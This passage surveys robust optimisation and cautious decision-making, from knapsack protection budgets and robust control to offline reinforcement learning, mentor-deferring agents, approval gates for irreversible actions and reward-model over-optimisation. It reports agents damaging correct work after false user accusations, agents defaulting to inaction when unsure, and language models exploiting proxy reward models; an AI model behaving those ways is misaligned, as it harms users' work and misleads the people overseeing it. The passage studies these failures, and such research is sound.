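More than $\Gamma$ items may turn out heavier than expected, but others will usually be lighter. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the probability of exceeding the limit with $n$ uncertain items is at most about

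$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma-1}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

Bertsimas and Sim tested this on a knapsack problem with 200 items, a weight limit of 4,000, and nominal weights between 20 and 29 that could be off by up to 10%. The best selection under the nominal weights was worth 5,592.

| Protection budget Γ | Bound on the chance of exceeding the limit | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 1.1% |
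| 36.8 | 0.57% | 1.5% |
| 82 | 0.0000005% | 3.3% |
| 200 | 0 | about 5.5% |

Without protection, the chance of exceeding the limit is around 50%. Giving up 1.5% of the value reduces it to 0.57% or less, and giving up the remaining 4% reduces it very little further. The budget needed for a given bound grows with the square root of the number of items, so it covers a smaller share of them in larger problems. A 1% bound requires protecting about 17% of the items when there are 200, but only 2.3% when there are 10,000.

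The loss in modelled performance is small because independent errors tend to cancel. They would not cancel if all the items had been weighed on one set of scales that read too low. A budget of 36.8 reserves at most 107 units of weight, so if every item were 3% heavier than modelled, the knapsack would exceed its limit. Full protection would easily cover the extra weight. Errors in an agent's model often share a cause, such as a gap in its training data, and a designer who treats them as independent will choose too little protection.

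Designers can also give up more modelled performance than a guarantee requires. Robust Markov decision processes usually use an uncertainty set large enough to contain the true model with high probability. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, call the resulting policies impractically conservative. The set only has to produce a value that the policy will achieve with the required probability, and a smaller set can do this without being a confidence region. Their method uses a Bayesian prior and optimises the set's size and location, which gives a less conservative policy with the same worst-case guarantee. A tighter set is worth looking for before accepting a lower level of protection.

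### What makes protection expensive

In linear control, the performance given up for protection depends on system properties that a designer can calculate. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies an LQR problem with two kinds of disturbance, random noise and an opponent with limited average power. The controller minimises the expected cost under both. A number $\gamma$ sets the opponent's penalty, and $\gamma^2$ corresponds to $\theta$ in the heater example.

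When $\gamma$ is large enough, the extra cost of the robust controller in the nominal model is at most proportional to $\sigma_w^2/(\gamma^4\nu)$ and at least proportional to $\sigma_w^2\eta^2/\gamma^4$, where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the noise. The omitted factors also depend on the system. The fourth power arises because protection changes the controller's gain in proportion to $1/\gamma^2$, and the nominal cost rises with the square of that change. The first bit of protection therefore raises the nominal cost very little. In the heater example, $\theta = 10$ raises it by 0.3% and $\theta = 5$ by 1.4%.

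Both $\nu$ and $\eta$ come from a matrix called the *controllability gramian*,

$$W = \sum_t A^t B B^\top (A^\top)^t,$$

which measures how easily inputs can push the state in each direction. $\nu$ is its smallest singular value, so it describes the direction that the controller finds hardest to push. $\eta$ is the largest singular value of the corresponding matrix for disturbances acting on the system under its nominal controller. Protection is cheap if the controller can easily push the state in every direction, and expensive if disturbances can easily push the controlled system in some direction.

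Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state system in which the action changes the second state, which then changes the first at a rate $\rho$. Over two steps, the smallest singular value of the gramian is about 0.04 when $\rho = 0.3$ and 0.49 when $\rho = 1.2$. As $\rho$ fell, the robust and ordinary controllers both performed worse, and the gap in nominal cost between them widened. Robustness can therefore increase nominal cost most in the systems that most need protection.

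They also compared four controllers on a linear model of a Boeing 747. With purely random noise, the ordinary optimal controller did best and the robust one came close. When the disturbance was partly random and partly predictable, with an average that drifted slowly up and down, the robust controller beat both extremes, the ordinary controller and the pure H-infinity controller, as well as a mixture of the two.

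Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, prove similar bounds for estimating the state from noisy measurements. In that setting, the amount of nominal performance given up for robustness depends on how well the measurements reveal the state. In their simulations of controllers that had to estimate the state, weak control and poor measurements compounded each other's effect on this loss. A better sensor can therefore improve nominal performance and reduce how much of it is given up for robustness.

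These results concern disturbances added to the state, and they do not show how much modelled performance to give up for protection against other errors. A smaller $\theta$ can even reduce the tolerance for an actuator that is stronger than modelled, as in the heater example.

### A robust policy that changed very little

Even a small loss of modelled performance is hard to justify if the robust policy does little better when the model is wrong. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports an example in which an agent divides its money between spending and saving. Its income each period is between 1 and 5 units, averaging 3.8 in the nominal model. Rawat computed policies for the nominal model and then tested them in a world where the average income was 2.4. An "oracle" policy, which is optimal for the poorer world, gives the best performance possible there.

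| Policy | Nominal world | Poorer world | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −4.941 | −8.694 | 76.0% |
| Robust, θ = 5 | −4.942 | −8.672 | 75.5% |
| Robust, θ = 2 | −4.948 | −8.486 | 71.5% |
| Oracle | −5.465 | −7.606 | 39.2% |

The robust policies spent less at each level of wealth and built up a reserve. At $\theta = 2$, this barely reduced performance in the nominal world, but the agent still lost 71.5% when incomes fell. Rawat attributes this to the method protecting against a range of nearby distributions rather than fitting the one that occurs.

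Regret is a better measure than degradation, which compares each policy with its own nominal score and so favours the oracle, whose nominal score is low. In the poorer world, the ordinary policy has a regret of 1.088, and the robust policy with $\theta = 2$ removes 0.208 of it, or about a fifth. The robust policy's nominal score is 0.007 lower, a loss of roughly a thirtieth of the gain. If the designer considers only these two worlds, the robust policy has the higher expected score once the poorer world's probability exceeds about 3%. The loss was worth accepting, and the results suggest that a stronger setting might have been worth trying.

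An ordinary robust policy would not prepare the agent for this change, because the two income distributions are too easy to tell apart. With 20 observations, the detection error is below 3%. A designer with that much data who guarded only against models with a detection error above 10% would therefore exclude the poorer world. That is reasonable if the only concern is a mistaken estimate, but not if the agent might lose its job next year. Past data cannot provide protection against future changes, so the designer has to judge what might change.

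### When caution means acting more strongly

The cautious consumer spends less, while the cautious heater uses more power. In economics, the debate over which way caution should push a policy began with William Brainard's *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967). Suppose a central bank wants an outcome $y$ to reach a target $y^\star$, and its action $u$ changes the outcome by $bu$, plus noise. The bank knows only that $b$ has mean $\bar b$ and standard deviation $\sigma_b$. If $b$ and the noise are independent, the expected squared miss is

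$$(\bar b u - y^\star)^2 + \sigma_b^2 u^2 + \text{constant},$$

and the best action is

$$u = \frac{y^\star}{\bar b}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\sigma_b^2/\bar b^2}.$$

A bank that knew $b = \bar b$ would choose $y^\star/\bar b$. If the standard deviation of $b$ is half its mean, the best action is 80% as strong. Economists call this *attenuation*. It happens because a stronger action makes the outcome more variable, so it doesn't require a worst-case rule or any special dislike of uncertainty.

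Uncertainty can make the best response weaker or stronger, depending on where the uncertainty lies. If the heater's strength varies randomly from hour to hour, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best response falls from 0.525 to 0.47 units of power per degree. If the heater is reliable but the share of a deviation that the room keeps varies, with a mean of 0.9 and the same standard deviation, the best response rises to 0.59. It rises because the uncertainty multiplies the deviation, so a large deviation makes the next hour less predictable. Removing the deviation quickly reduces the uncertainty the controller faces later.

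Ulf Söderström's *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002) also found that uncertainty about how long inflation persists can make a stronger response optimal. Giannoni's *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?* (2002) uses a two-player game to look for the best interest-rate rule among those that perform acceptably across a range of models. Giannoni's later paper, *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, adds uncertainty about shocks and finds that the robust rule is likely to respond more strongly to inflation and to the gap between actual and potential output.

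Other studies disagree about whether uncertainty calls for a stronger or weaker policy response. Deák, Levine, Mirza and Pearlman (2019) describe a rule designed for several economic models at once, weighted by how well each forecasts. It is more aggressive than the rules for single models and changes interest rates more gradually. Dück and Verona also use a large set of models in *Robust frequency-based monetary policy rules*, but they conclude that uncertainty calls for more restraint in responding to inflation. They aim to stabilise the economy at particular frequencies, so the two studies differ in their objectives as well as their models.

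A worst-case rule can make a policy act more strongly or more gently, depending on which model in the set the policy performs worst under, so neither response is cautious in general. The robust policy acts more strongly if the worst case is a room whose deviations grow, as it did for the slightly unstable one-state system, and more gently if the worst case is a heater four times as strong as modelled.

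This matters for AI agents that stop or do nothing when they are unsure. Inaction is also a policy, and its results depend on the model. In the nominal room, leaving the heater's power unadjusted has an expected discounted cost of 82, compared with 28 for the optimal policy. In a room where deviations grow by 14% an hour, its cost is infinite. For an agent that looks after a server with a nearly full disk, uncertainty about how fast the disk is filling is a reason to delete old files sooner, but uncertainty about whether anyone needs those files is a reason to delete fewer. A designer who makes inaction the default assumes that the second kind of uncertainty matters more. It is better to include inaction among the candidate policies and score it in the same models as the rest.

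### Choosing the level

To choose a level of protection, a designer first lists the models worth guarding against. Detection errors limit the list for modelling errors already present during data collection, and the designer adds specific changes that might happen later. The designer then computes a policy for each of several levels of protection, including none, and plots each policy's loss in the nominal model against its loss in the listed models.

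QuantEcon has a related plot for linear-quadratic problems. It solves the opponent's problem for a fixed policy at many values of $\theta$ and plots how the policy's worst value falls as the permitted model error grows. A robust policy's curve starts lower than the ordinary policy's but falls more slowly. The curves cross at the model error beyond which the robust policy has the better worst value. When the heater policies are compared directly on insulation, the policy for $\theta = 3$ does better than the ordinary one only if the room keeps about 100% of each deviation. A designer who is sure that the room loses heat faster than that has no reason to choose the $\theta = 3$ policy.

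Here are the expected discounted costs of the heater policies in the nominal room and in the room where deviations grow by 14% an hour.

| θ | Cost in the nominal room | Cost if deviations grow by 14% an hour |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 28.0 | 38.1 |
| 10 | 28.1 | 36.7 |
| 5 | 28.4 | 35.7 |
| 3 | 29.3 | 34.8 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 35.5 |

Moving from no protection to $\theta = 5$ lowers performance by 0.4 if the model is right and raises it by 2.4 if the other room is the real one. Moving on to $\theta = 3$ lowers it by another 1.0 in the first case but raises it by only another 0.8 in the second. At $\theta = 2$, the policy is worse in both rooms because it is designed for an even less stable one. The curve bends at around $\theta = 5$, so the designer would probably stop there, even though 100 hours of data would allow $\theta = 3$ under a 10% threshold.

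The apparent position of a bend depends on the axis scales, so it is worth checking against the probability of each model. If these are the only two possible rooms, $\theta = 5$ beats no protection once the unstable room has a probability of about 14%, but lowering $\theta$ further to 3 is better only above about 54%. If the nominal policy is unstable in one of the listed models, the curve may have a cliff instead of a bend, and the designer should choose a level of protection some distance beyond it.

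The designer should fix the level before the final tests, to avoid the optimizer's curse. Choosing the level that scores best on those tests would also probably give too little protection if the tests contain no rare failures. The designer should record the chosen level, the models it covers, the expected loss in the nominal model, and when to recalculate. For the heater, the designer might recheck the detection error after every 100 hours of readings and raise $\theta$ only if the new readings still fit the nominal model.

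## Training cautious agents from recorded data or with a mentor

The designer of the room heater can correct the model as new readings arrive. In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent must instead learn its policy from a fixed set of recorded data, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, and cannot try anything out before deployment. This makes it the clearest test of conservatism in AI, because the agent cannot correct an overestimate by trying the action. An agent that learns by acting can be optimistic, since it will try the actions it overestimates and see their actual results.

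According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), offline methods usually lower the estimated value of uncertain actions, whereas online methods raise it so that the agent will try them. The drawback of lowering it is that the agent avoids actions that the data covers poorly, even when they are good.

### Lower confidence bounds

Suppose an agent must choose one of 21 machine settings from old logs. One setting is worth 1 and has 100 recorded trials. The other 20 are worth nothing and have one trial each. If each trial's random error has a standard deviation of 1, the highest score among the 20 worthless settings averages about 1.9. An agent that picks the setting with the highest recorded average will choose a worthless one about 97% of the time.

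A *lower confidence bound* is an estimate minus a margin for its uncertainty. With a margin of three standard errors, the well-tested setting's estimate falls by 0.3 and each of the others falls by 3. An agent that ranks the settings by these bounds chooses a worthless one only about 0.2% of the time. But if one of the settings with a single trial were really worth 3, the cautious agent would choose it only 24% of the time, compared with about 85% for the agent that ignores uncertainty.

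Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved what this kind of caution guarantees. In the simplest case, let $\mu(a)$ be the true value of action $a$, $\hat\mu(a)$ its estimate and $\Gamma(a)$ the margin. Suppose that every estimate is within its margin of the truth. If $\hat a$ has the highest lower bound and $a^\star$ is the best action, then

$$\mu(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(a^\star) - \Gamma(a^\star) \;\ge\; \mu(a^\star) - 2\Gamma(a^\star).$$

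The outer inequalities hold because the estimates are within their margins, and the middle one holds because the agent chose the highest lower bound. The regret is therefore at most $2\Gamma(a^\star)$, which depends only on how well the data cover the best action. Without the penalty, the limit is $\Gamma(a^\star) + \Gamma(\hat a)$, and $\hat a$ could be the most poorly tested action. In the example, the cautious agent's regret is at most 0.6 when the well-tested setting is best, but the limit is 6, too loose to be useful, when the best setting has only one trial.

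For tasks with many steps, Jin and colleagues work backwards from the last step. At each step they estimate the value of every action from the data, subtract the margin, and keep the action with the highest result. The regret is then at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h, a_h)\big],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and the expectation follows the path of the optimal policy $\pi^\star$.

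The data don't have to cover every state and action, and the actions in them could have been chosen in any way. But the data must come from the environment in which the agent will act, and the margins must be valid. For the regret to shrink as data accumulate, the data must also cover the states the optimal policy visits and the actions it takes there. Jin and colleagues show that the regret then falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of recorded episodes, if rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

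They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case in this linear setting. This supports caution less than it may seem to, because the proof compares methods only by how each does in the environment that is hardest for it. A less cautious method could still do better in most environments.

Early margins were often larger than necessary because they assumed that the future value after an action could vary over the whole possible range. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes later margins based on the estimated variance of that value. If future values could range from 0 to 100 but their standard deviation after some action is only 5, the main part of the margin is about a twentieth as large.

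### Penalties inside a learned model

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, built caution into a learned world model. They train several neural networks on the recorded data, simulate short runs from recorded states, and train a policy on a mixture of real and simulated data. In the simulated runs, they replace the reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error for that state and action and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

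The simulation lemma limits the error from a single step, and this limit determines how large the penalty should be. If $u$ is an upper limit on the probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states at that step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error is at most $\gamma u/(1-\gamma)$. Setting $\lambda = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ makes the penalty $\lambda u$ equal to this limit. No policy can then score higher in the penalised model than in reality, even by exploiting the model's errors.

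Yu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$V(\hat\pi, M) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \big\{V(\pi, M) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big\},$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the total discounted value of $u$ along the paths that $\pi$ takes in the model. The agent should therefore do nearly as well as the policy that collected the data, because the model is fairly accurate there. It can do much better if a good policy stays where the model is reliable.

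This penalty is severe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda$ is 99, so misplacing 1% of the probability cancels almost the entire reward for a step. Nobody can calculate a true upper limit on a neural network's error, so Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts and adjust $\lambda$ by hand. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee, so the proof does not cover the algorithm they run.

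MOPO nevertheless worked well for its time. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, it averaged 37 across 12 sets of recordings from simulated walking and running robots. A similar method without the penalty averaged 24, and MOPO beat it on 11 of the 12 sets. The exception was a set of partly expert recordings from a one-legged robot, where the penalty reduced the score from 56 to 24. Imitating the recorded actions scored 112 on that set.

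MOPO could also outperform the behavior in its data. Yu and colleagues trained it on recordings of a robot running, but added a reward for jumping. Under the new reward, the best recorded run scored about 1,800 and MOPO scored about 4,000.

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year, replaces the gradual penalty with a threshold. If the model is too uncertain about a transition, the simulated run moves to a bad state and stays there. Suppose a shortcut saves 10 points but includes two uncertain steps, each with a penalty of 3. MOPO would take it for a net gain of 4, while MOReL would refuse it if the uncertainty of either step exceeded the threshold. Yu and colleagues consider MOPO's flexibility an advantage because an agent can take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. But if one of those steps could destroy the robot, a penalty of 3 would be far too small.

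Newer methods build on both of these. In a comparison by Ni and colleagues on a later version of the same 12 datasets, MOPO scores an average of 70, while several newer cautious methods average between 80 and 84. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with a different training algorithm to learn policies for real robots from recorded data.

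### NEUBAY: dropping the penalty

Ni and colleagues ask whether agents trained only on recorded data need deliberate caution. Their agent NEUBAY, released in December 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, maximises its average performance over a set of plausible models.

In the earlier example of two slot machines with data from only one, a heavily penalised agent plays the known machine forever. NEUBAY tries the other machine briefly, then settles on whichever is better. Suppose the known machine pays half the time. Over 100 plays, an agent that tries the unknown machine ten times loses about three wins if that machine pays 20% of the time. If it pays 80% of the time and the agent stays with it, the agent gains about 30 wins. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, the adaptive agent did slightly worse than the cautious one when the unknown machine was worse than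 the known one, and much better when the unknown machine was better.

To learn this behaviour, NEUBAY trains 100 networks on the data and treats each as a possible world. Each simulated run uses one network, picked at random, from start to finish. The policy has a memory but isn't given the identity of that network, so it has to learn to infer from experience what kind of world it is in.

Removing the penalty brings back overestimated values, and NEUBAY controls them with very long simulated runs. A run of $H$ steps estimates the value of an action as

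$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j \hat r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H \hat Q_{t+H},$$

where $\hat r$ is a simulated reward and $\hat Q$ is the agent's own estimate of everything that happens afterwards. That estimate is the part most likely to be too high. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 50 adds 48 to the total after a 5-step run but only 4 after a 256-step run.

The model's errors also build up over longer runs, so most earlier methods kept runs short. NEUBAY limits this build-up by including a normalisation layer in its networks, which restricts how far the predicted state can move in one step. It also cuts off a run when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data.

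NEUBAY therefore drops the penalty but still cuts off a run in the model when uncertainty gets too high. It then uses its own value estimate for the rest of the run, whereas MOReL would assign a bad outcome. On the 12 locomotion datasets, lowering the cut-off to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data reduced NEUBAY's average score from 80 to 23, because shorter runs led to severe overestimation. In most tasks, the longest runs lasted at least 256 steps.

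#### Results on 33 datasets

NEUBAY achieved the best average score so far on 7 of 33 datasets, and 3 of those improvements were statistically significant. Cautious methods still did better on average in every group of tasks.

| Group of tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best cautious model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand (Adroit) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
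| Maze navigation (AntMaze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

(The best cautious method differs between groups, so NEUBAY is competing with several specialists.)

Data quality explains much of the pattern. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor behaviour and on 5 of 7 with medium-quality behaviour and reasonably varied actions, but on only 3 of 15 with medium-quality behaviour and a narrow range of actions. When the recorded behaviour is already fairly good and the data show little else, an agent has less to gain from departing from it, and its model is more likely to be wrong about what happens if it does.

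Ni and colleagues also tested NEUBAY with a penalty added, which is a fairer test of caution than comparing unrelated algorithms. No single level of caution was best for every dataset. On the locomotion tasks, small penalties barely changed the average score and the largest reduced it from 80 to 57, but the right penalty raised one robot's score from 54 to 106. In the mazes, every penalty they tried made NEUBAY worse, so the cautious method's large lead there must have some other cause.

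Adaptation seems to matter less on the locomotion tasks than the slot machine example suggests. Without its memory, NEUBAY still averaged 76 on the D4RL locomotion tasks and did slightly better on the NeoRL ones than it had with memory. Most of its success on these tasks therefore seems to come from better use of the model, although memory was essential in the mazes.

Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, as is common in this field. A hospital with only old records could not do this, so the published scores of both cautious and neutral methods are probably higher than a real offline user would get.

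### When one trial can be fatal

Trying the second slot machine is sensible because a loss wastes only one play. Suppose instead that this machine pays 80% of the time, but with probability $p$ the first play ends the session. Over 100 plays, staying with the known machine earns 50 wins on average and switching earns $80(1-p)$, so an agent that maximises its average should switch if $p$ is below 37.5%. If ending the session also causes damage worth 1,000 wins, the agent should switch only if $p$ is below about 2.8%.

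Averaging can therefore lead to cautious choices if the model includes both the danger and how harmful it would be. An ensemble trained on recorded data may include neither. If the data contain no fatal accidents, the networks are unlikely to predict one, and a danger that none of the 100 networks predicts has no effect on the choice. Ni and colleagues accept that designers can bring back the penalty where safety is critical, but the penalty cannot help with a danger that all the networks miss.

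Average-case adaptation is reasonably safe when the agent can recover from any single mistake and will act for long enough to benefit from what it learns. A film recommender and a robot training in a simulator both meet these conditions. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) guarantee in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* that their agent's average violation of a safety limit approaches zero over many episodes. The total violation can keep growing, which is acceptable only because the system returns to its starting state after every episode.

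Without such resets, learning can be impossible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untested actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. Neither optimism nor caution can guarantee a good result, so the agent needs prior knowledge or someone to ask.

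### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent that does both. It starts with a prior over a countable set of world models, which must include the true one, and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches $\beta$, then finds the policy with the best worst-case value across those models. A larger $\beta$ includes more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

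The agent can also let a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe, choose the next action. To decide whether to defer, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero.

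Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event. For the true world $\mu$, imagine a twin, $\mu_E$, that is identical until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As long as $E$ has not happened, both worlds predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can separate them. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent's set includes the twin, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers another action or defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time on its own initiative is at least

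$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world and $c_E$ is the twin's prior probability divided by $w(\mu)$.

The guarantee holds for any $E$ simple enough for the agent's class of models to represent, even if the designer has not described or thought of it. It is therefore one of the few guarantees that cover failures nobody has foreseen.

But it requires extreme pessimism. If $w(\mu) = 0.1$ and $c_E = 0.001$, limiting the risk to 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.999999. Letting the mentor make all the decisions at first can help, because it raises the probability the agent assigns to the true world before the agent takes over. The theorem also applies to good events, so an agent this pessimistic will probably not be the first to try a new cure. It can still improve on its mentor in familiar ways. For example, if a mentor chooses between two actions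 by tossing a coin, the agent learns to favour the better one.

The computation is intractable in general, and the results about the mentor hold only in the limit, with no bound on how often the agent will ask for help. Plaut and colleagues also point out that the performance guarantee compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current position, so an agent that has already ruined everything can count as doing as well as the mentor would from there. The safety theorem rules out most such ruin, but only for events that the mentor would not cause.

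### Learning when to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell later tried to limit how often the agent asks for help, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). They measure success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the agent's whole life. This is much stricter than a low average risk, because a 0.1% risk per decision becomes a 63% risk over 1,000 decisions. They prove that in general, an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a world without catastrophes, both the rate of asking and the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor can approach zero.

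The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn rewards. It assumes that an action the mentor considers safe in one state is probably safe in similar states. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent takes it if the mentor has already chosen that action in a state close enough to the current one. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, it doesn't need probabilities for possible worlds, only a way to measure how far apart two states are.

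With $T$ decisions and states described by $n$ numbers, the bound on the number of questions grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The table applies this formula to a million decisions, ignoring constant factors.

| Numbers describing the state | Share of decisions on which the agent asks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

With ten numbers, the share falls to 10% only after about $10^{22}$ decisions. These are upper bounds, and real problems may be easier, especially if a few features capture what matters for safety. Still, the bounds suggest that a mentor would have to supervise an agent in a complicated environment for a very long time.

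A simpler approach for AI agents that use software tools is to have them ask for approval before actions that are hard to undo. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that such agents should be able to abstain when unsure, because they may be unable to recover a deleted record or recall a payment, whereas a chatbot can correct a wrong answer. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into five classes by what someone could restore afterwards, and by default requires approval for the three least reversible classes. The agent doesn't need to recognise its own uncertainty, but this method relies on actions being labelled correctly and on working backups.

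Some evidence suggests that this kind of check helps. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents whose users falsely accused them of mistakes, which often led the agents to damage correct work. Blocking irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut this over-correction from about 42% to 12%. A written rule requiring evidence before the agent reversed verified work cut it to 13%. A third method, which blocked the next irreversible action after detecting a failure, cut it to 11% and prevented damage even when the agent had already accepted the false accusation.

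## Limiting optimisation when the objective is uncertain

The previous section assumed that agents had the right goal but could be wrong about the consequences of their actions. Often the goal itself is uncertain. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict their choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

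Choosing answers that a reward model scores highly partly selects for answers whose scores are too high, as in the optimizer's curse. The curse alone would only make the chosen answers look better than they are. In practice, optimising hard enough against a reward model can also make the answers worse.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised against the proxies and recorded the gold score as the true reward.

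They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n* draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence of the new policy from the starting policy. For best-of-n this is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 when $n = 100$. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward relative to the starting policy followed

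$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the best $n$ were 100, best-of-n would lose its whole gain only at about 5 million samples. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

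Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger language model did not over-optimise sooner.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may give high scores to answers that are far too long. Random noise cannot explain the decline, because if the proxy score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward would keep rising with the score, only more slowly. The experiment leaves out mistakes by human judges, who may prefer an answer that only looks right.

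Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, and found that these methods over-optimise too and that the reinforcement learning formula fits them well.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy within a KL divergence of $K$ from the base cannot gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however much it knows. The data impose another limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most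 $2M$ answers, of which a share $p$ is relevant to any given prompt, and the best of $m$ normal draws beats the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. Together these give

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Optimising beyond $K \approx \log(pM)$ therefore has no benefit. With $p = 0.01$, the largest useful KL divergence is about 5.3 for 10,000 comparisons and 9.9 for a million. A hundred times as much data raises the largest possible gain by only 37%.

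Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$. A curve in $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, but the predicted form fitted better for the larger proxies.

The theorem limits the gain from optimisation but does not predict that the true reward will fall. Aouad and colleagues' proof uses an ideal proxy, the posterior mean of the true reward, which is right on average for every policy that uses the same data. Extra optimisation against such a proxy brings no benefit but does no harm. An ordinary reward model lacks this property, so optimisation could do harm even below $\log(pM)$, which is better read as the point where the benefits run out.

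### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that limits its own optimisation. It starts from a trusted *base distribution* over actions, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by their probability. It then ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

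The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let $D(a)$ be the base's probability of action $a$, and $c(a) \ge 0$ the harm from that action that the objective fails to count. The quantilizer picks among the top actions in proportion to $D$, so it never picks any action with probability above $D(a)/q$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}.$$

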